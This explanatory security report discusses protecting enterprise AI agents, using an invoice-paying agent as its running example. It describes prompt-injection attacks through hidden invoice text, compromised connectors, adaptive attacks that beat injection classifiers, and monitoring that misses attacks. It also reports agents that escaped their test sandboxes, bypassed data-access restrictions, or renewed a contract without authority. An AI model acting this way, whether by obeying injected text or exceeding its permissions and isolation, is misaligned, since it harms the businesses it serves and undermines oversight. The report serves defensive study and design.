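To remove a compromised connector, a company has to know where it is installed. CoSAI recommends a central inventory with the version, owner and purpose of each connector, and a procedure for removing them completely. The inventory also helps with connectors that haven't been attacked but are no longer maintained, which the NSA notes include many popular ones. After a compromise, the company also has to revoke the connector's access token, because an attacker who has copied it can keep using it after the program is deleted.

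### Four incidents

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security disclosed that `postmark-mcp`, an npm package for sending email through the Postmark service, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. Fifteen earlier versions had behaved normally. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, which indicates exposure rather than the number of victims. Its developer had no connection with Postmark, so verifying the publisher would have raised doubts from the start. The official MCP registry had begun checking names only that month, and its rules don't govern npm. Pinning would have kept existing users on an earlier version, and reviewing the code before updating could have revealed the change, but users who installed updates automatically had neither protection. Comparing tool definitions would probably have missed the change, since the tool still did what its description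 said.

The attackers who published malicious skills in early 2026 didn't build trust with harmless versions first. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, and reported in February that 341 were malicious. Many contained instructions for users to install an additional program that was malware. A curated registry that reviewed instructions as well as code could have kept many of them out, but at the time anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. ClawHub began scanning uploads for malware after the disclosure.

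On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI that stole credentials. LiteLLM is a Python library that gives applications a common way to call many different models, and it had tens of millions of downloads a month at the time. The releases appeared under the project's real name, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped, but LiteLLM's maintainers reported that its official container image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies.

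The most recent case followed much the same course. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that on 17 November 2026 attackers published two normal-looking releases of Microsoft Agent Framework, a package for building agents, that contained malicious code. The code stole access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for services that build and publish software. The first release appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC. By 21:13 it was gone, but a second malicious release had become the latest version, so removing the first was not enough to protect people who automatically installed the newest release.

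The framework has about 190,000 downloads a month, or roughly 260 an hour. Many downloads come from automated systems, so the hourly figure is only a rough guide to how many machines a malicious release might reach in that time. Pinning an earlier, reviewed version would have kept out both releases, as would waiting a day before installing any new release. Each user decides whether to adopt such measures, and there seems to be no count of how many had done so.

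The LiteLLM and Microsoft packages are libraries for building agents, not connectors or skills in the narrow sense, and the malicious part was ordinary code. They still matter for connector security because a connector may depend on such a library, and an attacker could use the stolen credentials to reach systems not mentioned in any tool description.

### How well scanners detect malicious skills and connectors

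*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces with a scanner that combined conventional code analysis with a language model's reading of the text. It reported that 86.7% of the skills the scanner flagged had a security problem (precision), and that the scanner flagged 82.5% of the skills that had one (recall).

These figures cover all vulnerabilities, including careless mistakes. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the skills, while the researchers reported that 5.2% had severe patterns that strongly suggested malice. The results therefore don't show how often the scanner would recognise a deliberately disguised malicious skill.

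A scanner's alarms are also less reliable when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 1% of the skills in a marketplace of 10,000 are malicious, and that a scanner catches 82.5% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch about 83 malicious skills and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. A marketplace could still use the scanner to choose which skills people should read first. Blocking every flagged skill automatically would anger many honest developers and still let about 17 malicious skills through.

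Scanners can be much better at detecting malicious code. Endor Labs says it detected both Microsoft Agent Framework releases within three minutes of publication. This is the company's account of its own product, and two successes don't show how many attacks it misses or how many harmless packages it flags. The incident also involved credential-stealing code, which package scanners are built to find, so it provides little evidence about whether they would catch a harmful sentence in a tool description.

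The NSA names several MCP scanners that look for connectors with no login, known flaws or unrestricted internet access. These are useful checks on configuration, though a connector could pass them all and still have a poisoned description. The agency says proxies that inspect MCP traffic are at an early stage and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

### The invoice agent's email connector

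The invoice company first looks for a connector from its email provider and confirms the publisher's name on the provider's website. If the connector is available as a package, an engineer copies one version and its dependencies into a private registry, records their hashes and configures the agent to install only from that registry.

A reviewer then reads the code and the tool definitions. The reviewer expects descriptions of reading, searching and sending email, but any mention of bank details, other connectors or additional recipients needs an explanation. The company records the hash of the approved tool list, names an owner for the connector and has the client withhold any tool whose definition changes.

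The owner could now block a change like the one in `postmark-mcp`, because they see how the new code differs from the old before the agent receives the update. An added recipient is easy to notice in a short comparison, but harder to notice in an update that rewrites half the program. If the provider hosts the connector, the company never sees the code. The company could compare the recipients in its mail server's log with those the agent requested, but it would discover the copying only after some messages had gone out.

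The company has to apply the same checks to the payment connector, because the model reads both sets of descriptions. It also has to limit what each tool can do in case the review misses something.

### What the safeguards cost

A company that pins a connector to one version also keeps that version's flaws. If the supplier fixes a serious vulnerability but the company reviews updates only once a month, attackers can have several weeks to exploit a published weakness. CoSAI therefore combines pinning with monitoring of security notices, staged updates and forced upgrades for connectors with known vulnerabilities.

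One compromise is to delay routine updates by a few days and review security fixes immediately. The delay is useful even if every other company waits too, because scanners examine packages when they are published. But an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix, so somebody still has to check it, probably under pressure. Compatibility is less of a problem, because the MCP project now promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

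Operators of curated registries decide which suppliers can easily reach customers, and may reject a competitor or favour their own products. A small developer may be unable to afford a long review. An attacker who takes over the operator's systems could distribute malware under an approval that thousands of companies rely on.

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry avoids some of this by accepting almost anything and leaving the selection to others. Its published interface also makes it easier for customers to switch marketplaces. The project still has considerable influence, because one MCP working group is responsible for the interface, the metadata format, the publishing checks and the moderation tools. The registry's backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, which have their own commercial interests in agents.

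A private registry leaves the decision with the company that bears the risk. The invoice company has to review two connectors and their updates, a modest amount of work. A bank with several hundred connectors would probably have to rely on a marketplace for most reviews and have its own staff review only those that can move money or read confidential data.

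## Agent identity, permissions and human approval

The invoice company has now reviewed both of its connectors, but each still gives the agent access to a whole service. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The company may have approved both the vendor and the amount, so the payment could pass every technical check, but nobody gave the agent authority to sign contracts. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals.

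An agent's access to a system has to be separate from its permission to take a particular action. The platform that runs the agent can enforce this separation with identities, credentials, policy checks and human approval.

### Google's three principles

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend three principles:

- Human controllers: every agent has a defined set of people who control it. The system distinguishes their instructions from other input and asks them to confirm critical or irreversible actions.
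- Limited powers: an agent's powers match its purpose and its controllers' tolerance for risk. It cannot extend them itself, and users can inspect and revoke them.
- Observable actions: the system records what the agent receives and does and, where feasible, how it plans.

SAIF has a matching control for each principle: Agent User Control, Agent Permissions and Agent Observability, which concerns logging. Google assigns all three to model consumers such as the invoice company.

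The platform can establish which instructions came through an authorised person's login, but it also has to check the model's actions because it can't ensure that the model follows only those instructions.

### One request through the platform

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $4,200. A well-designed platform could handle it in five steps:

1. The agent proves its identity with a cryptographic credential that belongs to it alone.
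2. The platform records on whose behalf the agent acts, in this case the accounts manager who set up automatic processing. The supplier's email started the work, but it gives the supplier no authority over the agent.
3. The platform issues a credential that allows one payment against this invoice and expires after 15 minutes.
4. The payment service checks the proposed account and amount against the company's records and limits.
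5. If the account is new or the amount is above a limit, the manager has to approve the payment.

In OpenAI's more detailed description, the platform creates a token for the whole task, tied to the running agent and to the person or system that started it. The agent's software then exchanges this token for narrower ones, each for a specific resource and action. OpenAI also recommends using credentials outside the model's context (the text the model works from), so that instructions hidden in an invoice, for example, cannot make the model reveal a key.

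If an agent misbehaves, the company has to both stop it and revoke its access. A token the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and revoking a credential doesn't halt a job already under way.

### Why shared accounts and long-lived keys fail

Many organisations give AI agents an employee's login or a permanent key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes both practices as old mistakes that agents are making common again.

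If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, the payment records would name the clerk even when the agent had acted. If several agents shared a service account, the records would not show which agent had acted. Each agent would also have every permission that any of them needed, and after an attack on one, the company could not close the account without stopping the others.

A static key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests. Anyone who has the key can use it, and people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If the theft happens at a random moment in the credential's lifetime, the thief can use a 90-day key for 45 days on average, but a 15-minute token for only seven and a half minutes.

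The ratio measures the period of exposure, not the expected loss. A thief with a program ready could send several payments in seven minutes, so the token also has to limit what its holder can do. An attacker who controls the agent can keep requesting new tokens. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key. DPoP doesn't help when hidden text misleads the genuine agent, because that agent has both the token and the key.

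The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that each agent have its own keys or certificates. It also advises organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any not in it.

### NIST's concept paper, OAuth and SPIFFE

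Most of the standards for these steps predate AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST (2026) propose a project to demonstrate these standards on agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would build the examples in its laboratories with commercial products and publish a practice guide.

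The table shows how the main identity standards in their draft could serve the invoice agent.

| Standard | What it provides | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Cryptographic identities for running programs | Show the payment service which program is calling |
| OAuth | Tokens that grant limited access | Allow payments without giving the agent the manager's password |
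| OpenID Connect | A standard way to confirm who a user is | Identify the clerk who started a task |
| SCIM | Creation, updating and removal of identities across systems | Close the agent's accounts when the company retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Access rules based on attributes of users and resources | Limit the agent to invoices from approved suppliers |

SPIFFE could establish that a request came from the invoice agent, but not whether the agent may pay anyone. OAuth could give the agent a token for making payments, and the Model Context Protocol already uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents' access. A conventional OAuth token describes access in broad terms, such as "create payments". NIST mentions a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which allows finer detail, and the invoice company could use it to specify the supplier and the amount. Even then,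 the payment service can only check the request against the token, so a payment for a fraudulent invoice would pass that check if the platform had issued a token for it.

Booth and colleagues mostly pose questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. They also ask about information that an agent combines from several sources. For example, a clerk might be allowed to read each supplier's prices but not a comparison of all of them, and rules for individual files wouldn't enforce that limit.

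The proposed project covers agents that a business runs for itself. It may later cover agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not initially help the invoice company deal with a supplier's own agent. It also excludes systems that only look up reference material to improve their answers.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the description of a November conference session. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that respondents to a separate NIST request about agent security agreed that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments", and the centre now accepts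 feedback with no deadline.

Cloud providers are already releasing identity services for agents, ahead of the guide. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* reports that Google's Auth Manager is generally available. It keeps credentials in a central vault and renews the tokens through which users delegate access to agents. Google's support for signed identity tokens that agents can present to services outside its cloud is still in preview and may change before full release. Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID as a preview in May 2025, and AWS made AgentCore Identity generally available that October.

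### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity and a fresh token can still be a confused deputy, misusing authority delegated to it. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, because the agent uses its own on the attacker's behalf.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity.

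In another of their examples, somebody outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A platform can prevent this by considering the user's permissions as well as the agent's. If *A* is the set of actions allowed to the agent, *U* the set allowed to the person it acts for, and *T* the set that the task needs, the platform should permit only

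*P* = *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*,

the actions that appear in all three sets. Deleting logs is in *A* but not in *U*, so the platform refuses.

The rule is less effective against the invoice with hidden text. The agent and the accounts manager are both permitted to make payments, and the task is to pay an invoice, so the rule allows a payment to the fraudster unless *T* also specifies the account.

### Permissions that adapt to the task

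Under SAIF's Agent Permissions control, least privilege is an upper limit on an agent's access. Within that limit, the agent's access should adapt to the user's request and to trusted information about its context. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an assistant that loses the ability to delete files while it helps with creative writing.

Adaptive permissions require something to decide what the current task is. If a model decides after reading an invoice, text in the invoice could mislead it into concluding that the task requires wider access. The invoice company can avoid this by fixing the permissions for each type of event in advance, so that the agent always gets the same narrow set for an incoming invoice. Adaptive permissions would be most useful for a general assistant that takes requests in everyday language, but they are also hardest to secure there because the assistant has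 no such list of events.

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result, even if the task has changed or an attacker has taken over a component. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends a central policy check for each request.

Google uses programs called policy engines, which run outside the model and intercept each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. An engine can check whether the action is reversible, whether it involves money and whether the agent has recently read untrusted data. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In one example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks purchases over $500 and requires confirmation for those between $100 and $500.

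Such rules are predictable and easy to test, but someone has to anticipate the harmful cases. With only the limits in Google's example, an attacker could make ten purchases of $90 without triggering a confirmation, so the company would also need a daily spending limit. Rules also work poorly when the right decision depends on context, as Díaz and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that sends an email after reading a document may be doing what the user wanted or helping an attacker steal data. Díaz and colleagues therefore add a second layer of defences that use models to judge inputs and plans, though attackers can fool these too.

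For the invoice agent, the most useful rule compares the payee's account with the company's existing supplier record. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means in the payment service. The rule would then apply no matter how an attacker had misled the agent. The rule only works if the agent cannot change the supplier record.

### Human approval and its limits

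Google's Agent User Control requires user approval for any action by which an agent would "alter user data or act on the user's behalf". Taken literally, this covers every payment the invoice agent makes and every routine reply it sends. Díaz and colleagues ask for confirmation only of critical or irreversible actions, and in their spending example, purchases below $100 do not need it. Their version is more practical because it causes less of the approval fatigue that CoSAI lists as a threat.

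NIST calls this problem consent fatigue and compares it with attacks in which a criminal who has someone's password sends repeated login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. NIST warns that agents that ask for approval too often could similarly train users to click "allow".

The comparison with login attacks shows that people can approve harmful requests without thinking, but it doesn't show how often they do so with agents. Login attackers deliberately flood their victims with requests, whereas most of an agent's requests come from ordinary work. NIST gives no error rate for agent approvals.

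The choice of which actions need approval still seems to matter. Suppose the invoice company pays 200 invoices a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. A clerk who approved every payment would see one fraud in 50 working days, among 9,999 genuine requests. Suppose instead that the platform required approval only for new or changed bank accounts, of which there are two a day. The clerk would then see 100 requests in the same period, including the fraud with the white text, and would have time to phone the supplier about each.

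If the agent writes the explanation in its own approval request, it could be misled into telling the clerk that the supplier has confirmed the new account. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination. For a payment, the platform could take the old account number from the company's records and the new one from the pending transaction, without using the agent's description.

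The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker who could manipulate the agent into making a payment might also manipulate it into treating the payment as routine and skipping approval.

Elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol, prompts users for further details during a task. NIST warns that someone could misuse it to obtain passwords, and notes that the protocol advises against using it for sensitive information. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of planned actions together. These would reduce interruptions, but the platform would have to ask for approval again whenever the agent departed from the plan.

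### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out a way to identify the agents that need supervision. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

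An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously unless it can start a new session with an empty context before using the third. Without that reset, it needs human approval or another reliable check.

The rule follows the path of a typical attack. Hostile text enters through A, reaches something valuable through B and causes harm through C, so removing any one of them stops the attack. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's private mail. The developer could restrict A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without access to real data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

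The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads outsiders' emails, has access to financial records and makes payments. Accepting emails only from known suppliers would be weak protection, because a criminal may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. Without the financial records, the agent could not compare invoices with orders. The company can restrict payments instead, by letting the agent pay only accounts already on file unless a person approves. An attacker might still cause an early or duplicate payment to a real supplier, but could not send money to a new account without approval.

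The company could also split the work between two sessions, one that reads the invoice and another that pays it. This helps only if a conventional program validates fields such as the invoice number and amount and passes nothing else to the paying session. A free-text summary could carry the hidden instructions into that session.

Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples, not measurements of attacks, and says the rule supplements, but does not replace, least privilege. The rule doesn't address ordinary mistakes. An agent that read only trusted internal records could still renew the document-signing subscription by mistake, and the rule would allow it because the agent would have B and C but not A. An agent with A and B but not C could mislead an employee who acts on its advice. Meta also acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms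 a warning.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Unsupervised payments hardly fit that description. A company that followed the advice could have the agent prepare each payment and a clerk submit it, but the clerk would again have to make 200 decisions a day.

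## Isolation, inspection and logging of running agents

The invoice agent opens attachments, runs code and reads text from strangers before it proposes a payment. Narrow permissions and a clerk's approval do little to control these steps, so the platform needs other safeguards while the agent is running.

Google combines fixed rules, which its policy engines apply, with model-based checks. Díaz and colleagues call this approach hybrid defence-in-depth. For the model-based checks, developers can train the agent's own model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. They can also add guard models, usually smaller ones, that look for signs of attack in inputs and outputs, and have a model predict whether a proposed plan will cause harm.

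Under one of Google's example rules, an agent that has read material from a suspicious source cannot send email outside the company unless the user approves. If the invoice company treated every invoice as suspicious, this rule would delay every routine query to a supplier. A model could often tell a routine query from a leak, but hidden text could mislead it, so Google keeps the rules to limit the worst outcome.

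Adding more model-based checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they both missed the same attacks.

### The isolated machine

The agent's task starts on a machine that limits which files and network addresses its code can use. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, published by Google in November 2026, describes Gemini browsing websites and running code by default inside microVMs, small virtual machines isolated by hardware. For the invoice agent, the attachment and the program that reads it would go inside such a machine. If the attachment contains malware, the damage should stay inside, and the platform can delete the machine afterwards. This isolation doesn't stop the agent from making a fraudulent payment through its approved connector.

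Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different form of isolation for each of three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer in a sandbox that limits writes to the project's workspace and blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a tool for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected. Developers can usually judge whether a command is dangerous, but many office workers can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement.

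Isolation can also reduce the number of approvals users have to give. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as requests accumulated. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. Claude Code runs largely without interruption inside it, whereas Google also inspects Gemini's commands and file edits inside the microVM.

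A platform also needs a rule for what happens if the sandbox doesn't start. On GitLab, a software development platform, an agent's job then runs without protection and logs a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make the job fail instead, although GitLab can't guarantee full isolation for projects that supply their own container images. The invoice company should choose the stricter setting, because a late payment usually costs less than a compromised payment system.

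Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Security software on a user's computer can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

### The isolation failures of 2026

In 2026, agents from three laboratories reached systems outside their test environments. According to IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI*, a Gemini agent entered the systems of three real companies during an external test in May, then stopped on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI reported a much smaller case in late September.

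After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* reports that the company found three incidents involving six runs. The testers had believed the environment was isolated, but it was connected to the internet. The incident rate, about 0.004% of runs, can't be used to estimate the risk elsewhere because it depends on how many runs used a faulty environment.

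These cases show that an organisation has to test whether its isolation works. The invoice company could try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's machine before deployment and after every change. It should also monitor network traffic from outside that machine, so that one configuration error doesn't disable both the isolation and the monitoring.

A model's own caution is not a reliable backup. Anthropic's test exercises presented the targets as simulated. One Claude model stopped after finding that it had reached an unrelated company's live system, but the models in the other two incidents did not stop.

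Models in these exercises were asked to attack computer systems, so the results don't show how often a payment agent would leave its machine. However, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows that unintended actions also occur outside such exercises. Some of Claude's actions there involved getting around restrictions on data access. Anthropic judged them much less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal real-world impact.

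Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests for about a month. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that evaluators must now use sealed sandboxes, stress-test them and monitor the models continuously. Anthropic also built a classifier as a second safeguard in case isolation fails again. It looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to leave the test environment, and it can block an action and alert a person.

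### Checks on incoming content

Before Gemini plans its next step, classifiers scan search results, web pages, emails and files for hidden instructions. Further checks look for injection as the model reads. For the invoice agent, these checks would have to determine whether the email and its attachment contain an attack.

Google doesn't specify what happens to a flagged document. The invoice company could send it to a clerk, since silently discarding it might leave a genuine supplier unpaid. If the classifier misses the white text, the fraudster's sentence reaches the model, and the later layers have to prevent the harm.

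Invoices are difficult to filter because genuine ones also contain instructions, such as "Please pay the account below within 30 days", and a fraudster could write much the same sentence. A stricter filter would catch more fraudulent text but also block many genuine invoices.

Anthropic recommends applying the same scrutiny to results from approved tools, because a trustworthy connector can deliver a hostile document. Its proxies can inspect these results before they reach the model. Inspection adds some delay, though the classifier used for it can be a small, fast model.

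### Rules on commands and outbound links

The invoice agent might write a short script to extract the line items from a PDF. In Gemini, a component called Policy Guardian inspects commands and file edits, along with any scripts they refer to, before they run. Fixed rules quickly approve routine operations, while a model compares ambiguous or riskier ones with the user's request and the session history.

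Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user to confirm it, or return feedback so that the agent tries a safer method. Feedback is useful for ordinary mistakes that don't require stopping the whole task. For instance, an agent may propose deleting an entire folder when it only needs to delete one temporary file.

Separate rules restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. These rules don't depend on detecting an attack, so they can still prevent a leak when every classifier has missed the hidden text. The invoice agent needs only a few destinations, such as the email provider, the payment service and the company's order system, so the platform can block all others.

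Anthropic now treats each entry on a list of approved addresses as permission to use every function available at that address. The invoice agent's access to the email service, for example, could let it write to anyone, so the company also needs a rule about whom it can email.

### Checks on proposed actions

After reading the invoice, the agent proposes a payment. Gemini's Action Safety Agent checks such proposals before they reach a website or connected tool. It compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the action. If the action would have real-world impact, the system pauses for confirmation, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool. Google also checks whole tasks at the start and blocks abusive ones, such as spam or bulk purchasing.

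This comparison should work best against actions that don't fit the task, such as the invoice agent trying to forward the entire mailbox. A payment to a fraudster's account does fit the task, so the fixed check against the supplier record is more dependable in that case.

Anthropic's design for Claude Duet, an agent that works while its user is away, also combines the two methods. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes an automated check, separate from the model doing the task, of whether each action matches the user's intent. There are also fixed limits: every payment needs approval, and transfers between bank accounts are forbidden even with approval.

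Another classifier checks Duet's outgoing messages for sensitive information. If it blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks may miss private information or block harmless messages.

### Safe display of output

The agent then writes the clerk a summary, which may contain links, images or code copied from an invoice. Google treats the display of this text as a security boundary because the text appears in an application the user trusts. The application has to control which parts are allowed to be active.

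Sanitising removes dangerous elements, while escaping converts code into ordinary characters so that the browser shows it instead of running it. Without these steps, an attacker may be able to run code in the clerk's browser, which is known as cross-site scripting. The right treatment depends on the format, because text that is harmless in a plain email can be dangerous on a web page.

A payment summary doesn't need images from other websites, so the application can refuse to load them and show every web address as plain text. It should also show any output it can't interpret as plain text. Safe display doesn't prevent the summary from containing false statements.

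### What the logs should contain

SAIF's Agent Observability control requires logging that makes an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning transparent and auditable. Logs help developers find faults, security staff investigate incidents and users understand what the agent did.

Díaz and colleagues want the logs to include the values sent to each tool and the agent's outputs. They also want every available action labelled by properties such as whether it only reads information or changes something. For a disputed payment, the invoice company would need the original email, the account number the agent sent, the result of each check and any approval by a clerk.

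The logs contain much of the data the company is trying to protect, so they need their own access limits and deletion dates. The agent shouldn't be able to alter them. If logging fails, the safest course is to stop new payments until it works again, because nobody could later reconstruct payments made without logs.

Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that once a hostile document has misled an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect documents before the model reads them, even though this takes time.

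### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's newer monitoring service analyses the logs while agents are in use. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a report from September 2026, describes the service as a private preview. It works in layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine learning models scan all the traffic and flag unusual sessions.
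2. A language model examines the flagged sessions in depth, gives a verdict and explains it in ordinary language.
3. Where necessary, a further analysis looks at individual tool calls and the values the agent sent.

In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has listed the entire catalogue. Each request is valid, and the agent may report no errors. The first pass flags the volume and repetition, and the second identifies that the user is systematically copying the catalogue. The resulting alert is rated "Critical" with a probability of 95%, which is an illustrative figure for this one verdict and not a measured accuracy rate.

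The service works outside the live task, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the action it is analysing. Developers can use its findings to block later tool calls. For the invoice agent, this might prevent a second fraudulent payment but not the first.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists strict requirements for using the service, including Google's own runtime and development kit, storage in a US region, and logs with the full text of prompts and responses. The service doesn't discover agents that fail to meet these requirements, so its list of monitored agents is not a complete inventory. The overview gives no rates for detection or false alarms. A companion service checks agents' scripts for malicious code, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*.

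The statistical first pass makes the system cheaper to run, but the language model examines only the sessions that pass flags. A single payment to a new account, on a day with 200 payments, may not look unusual in volume or timing, so the first pass could miss it. If the first pass catches 80% of attacks and the language model recognises 95% of those, the system finds 76% overall.

### Why most alerts can be false

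As with scanners for malicious skills, a monitor's alerts are less reliable when attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

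*R* = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of actions that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% would add just one correct alert in this example. Lowering *f* from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

A second pass can filter out many of the false alerts before people review them. If it kept 95% of the real alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 94 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. At five minutes each, people would need about 16 hours to review them instead of more than 840. These rates are assumptions, and the second pass might do worse if the harmless sessions that reached it closely resembled attacks.

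If the invoice agent took ten actions for each of its 200 daily invoices, it would take 500 working days to reach a million actions. The same monitor would raise about 20 alerts a day, which is manageable. But a clerk who found one real problem among roughly 100 false alarms every five days might soon stop looking closely.

### How injection defences perform in tests

Tests of injection defences often use a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can change their text when it fails. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks, using simulated agents that handled tasks in areas such as banking, travel and workplace messaging. In the adaptive tests, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had six rounds to improve the attack on each target. It had no access to the agent's internals and was told only whether each attack succeeded.

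The table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier for incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Model that cleans incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier for incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tool calls, with a model-based check | 2.6% | 6.4% |

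The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so even the weakest of these four defences gave some protection. PIGuard's perfect score against fixed attacks was still misleading. Results also depend on the underlying model. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a low success rate on that model would be little evidence that a defence works.

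Protection often made the agents less useful. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, partly because they removed text that the agent needed. DRIFT lowered the share by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL, which tracks where information comes from, was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

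Attacks succeeded more often when the user left more of the decision to outside content. The adaptive attack against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini worked in 54.2% of tasks where the content determined what to do, but in only 17.3% of tasks where the user had specified everything. The invoice agent falls between these cases because it is instructed to make a payment but gets the details from the invoice.

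Two defences, Progent and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Progent restricts tool calls. ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value to the user, much as the invoice company's payment rule accepts only an account in the supplier record.

People have also attacked agents in large contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

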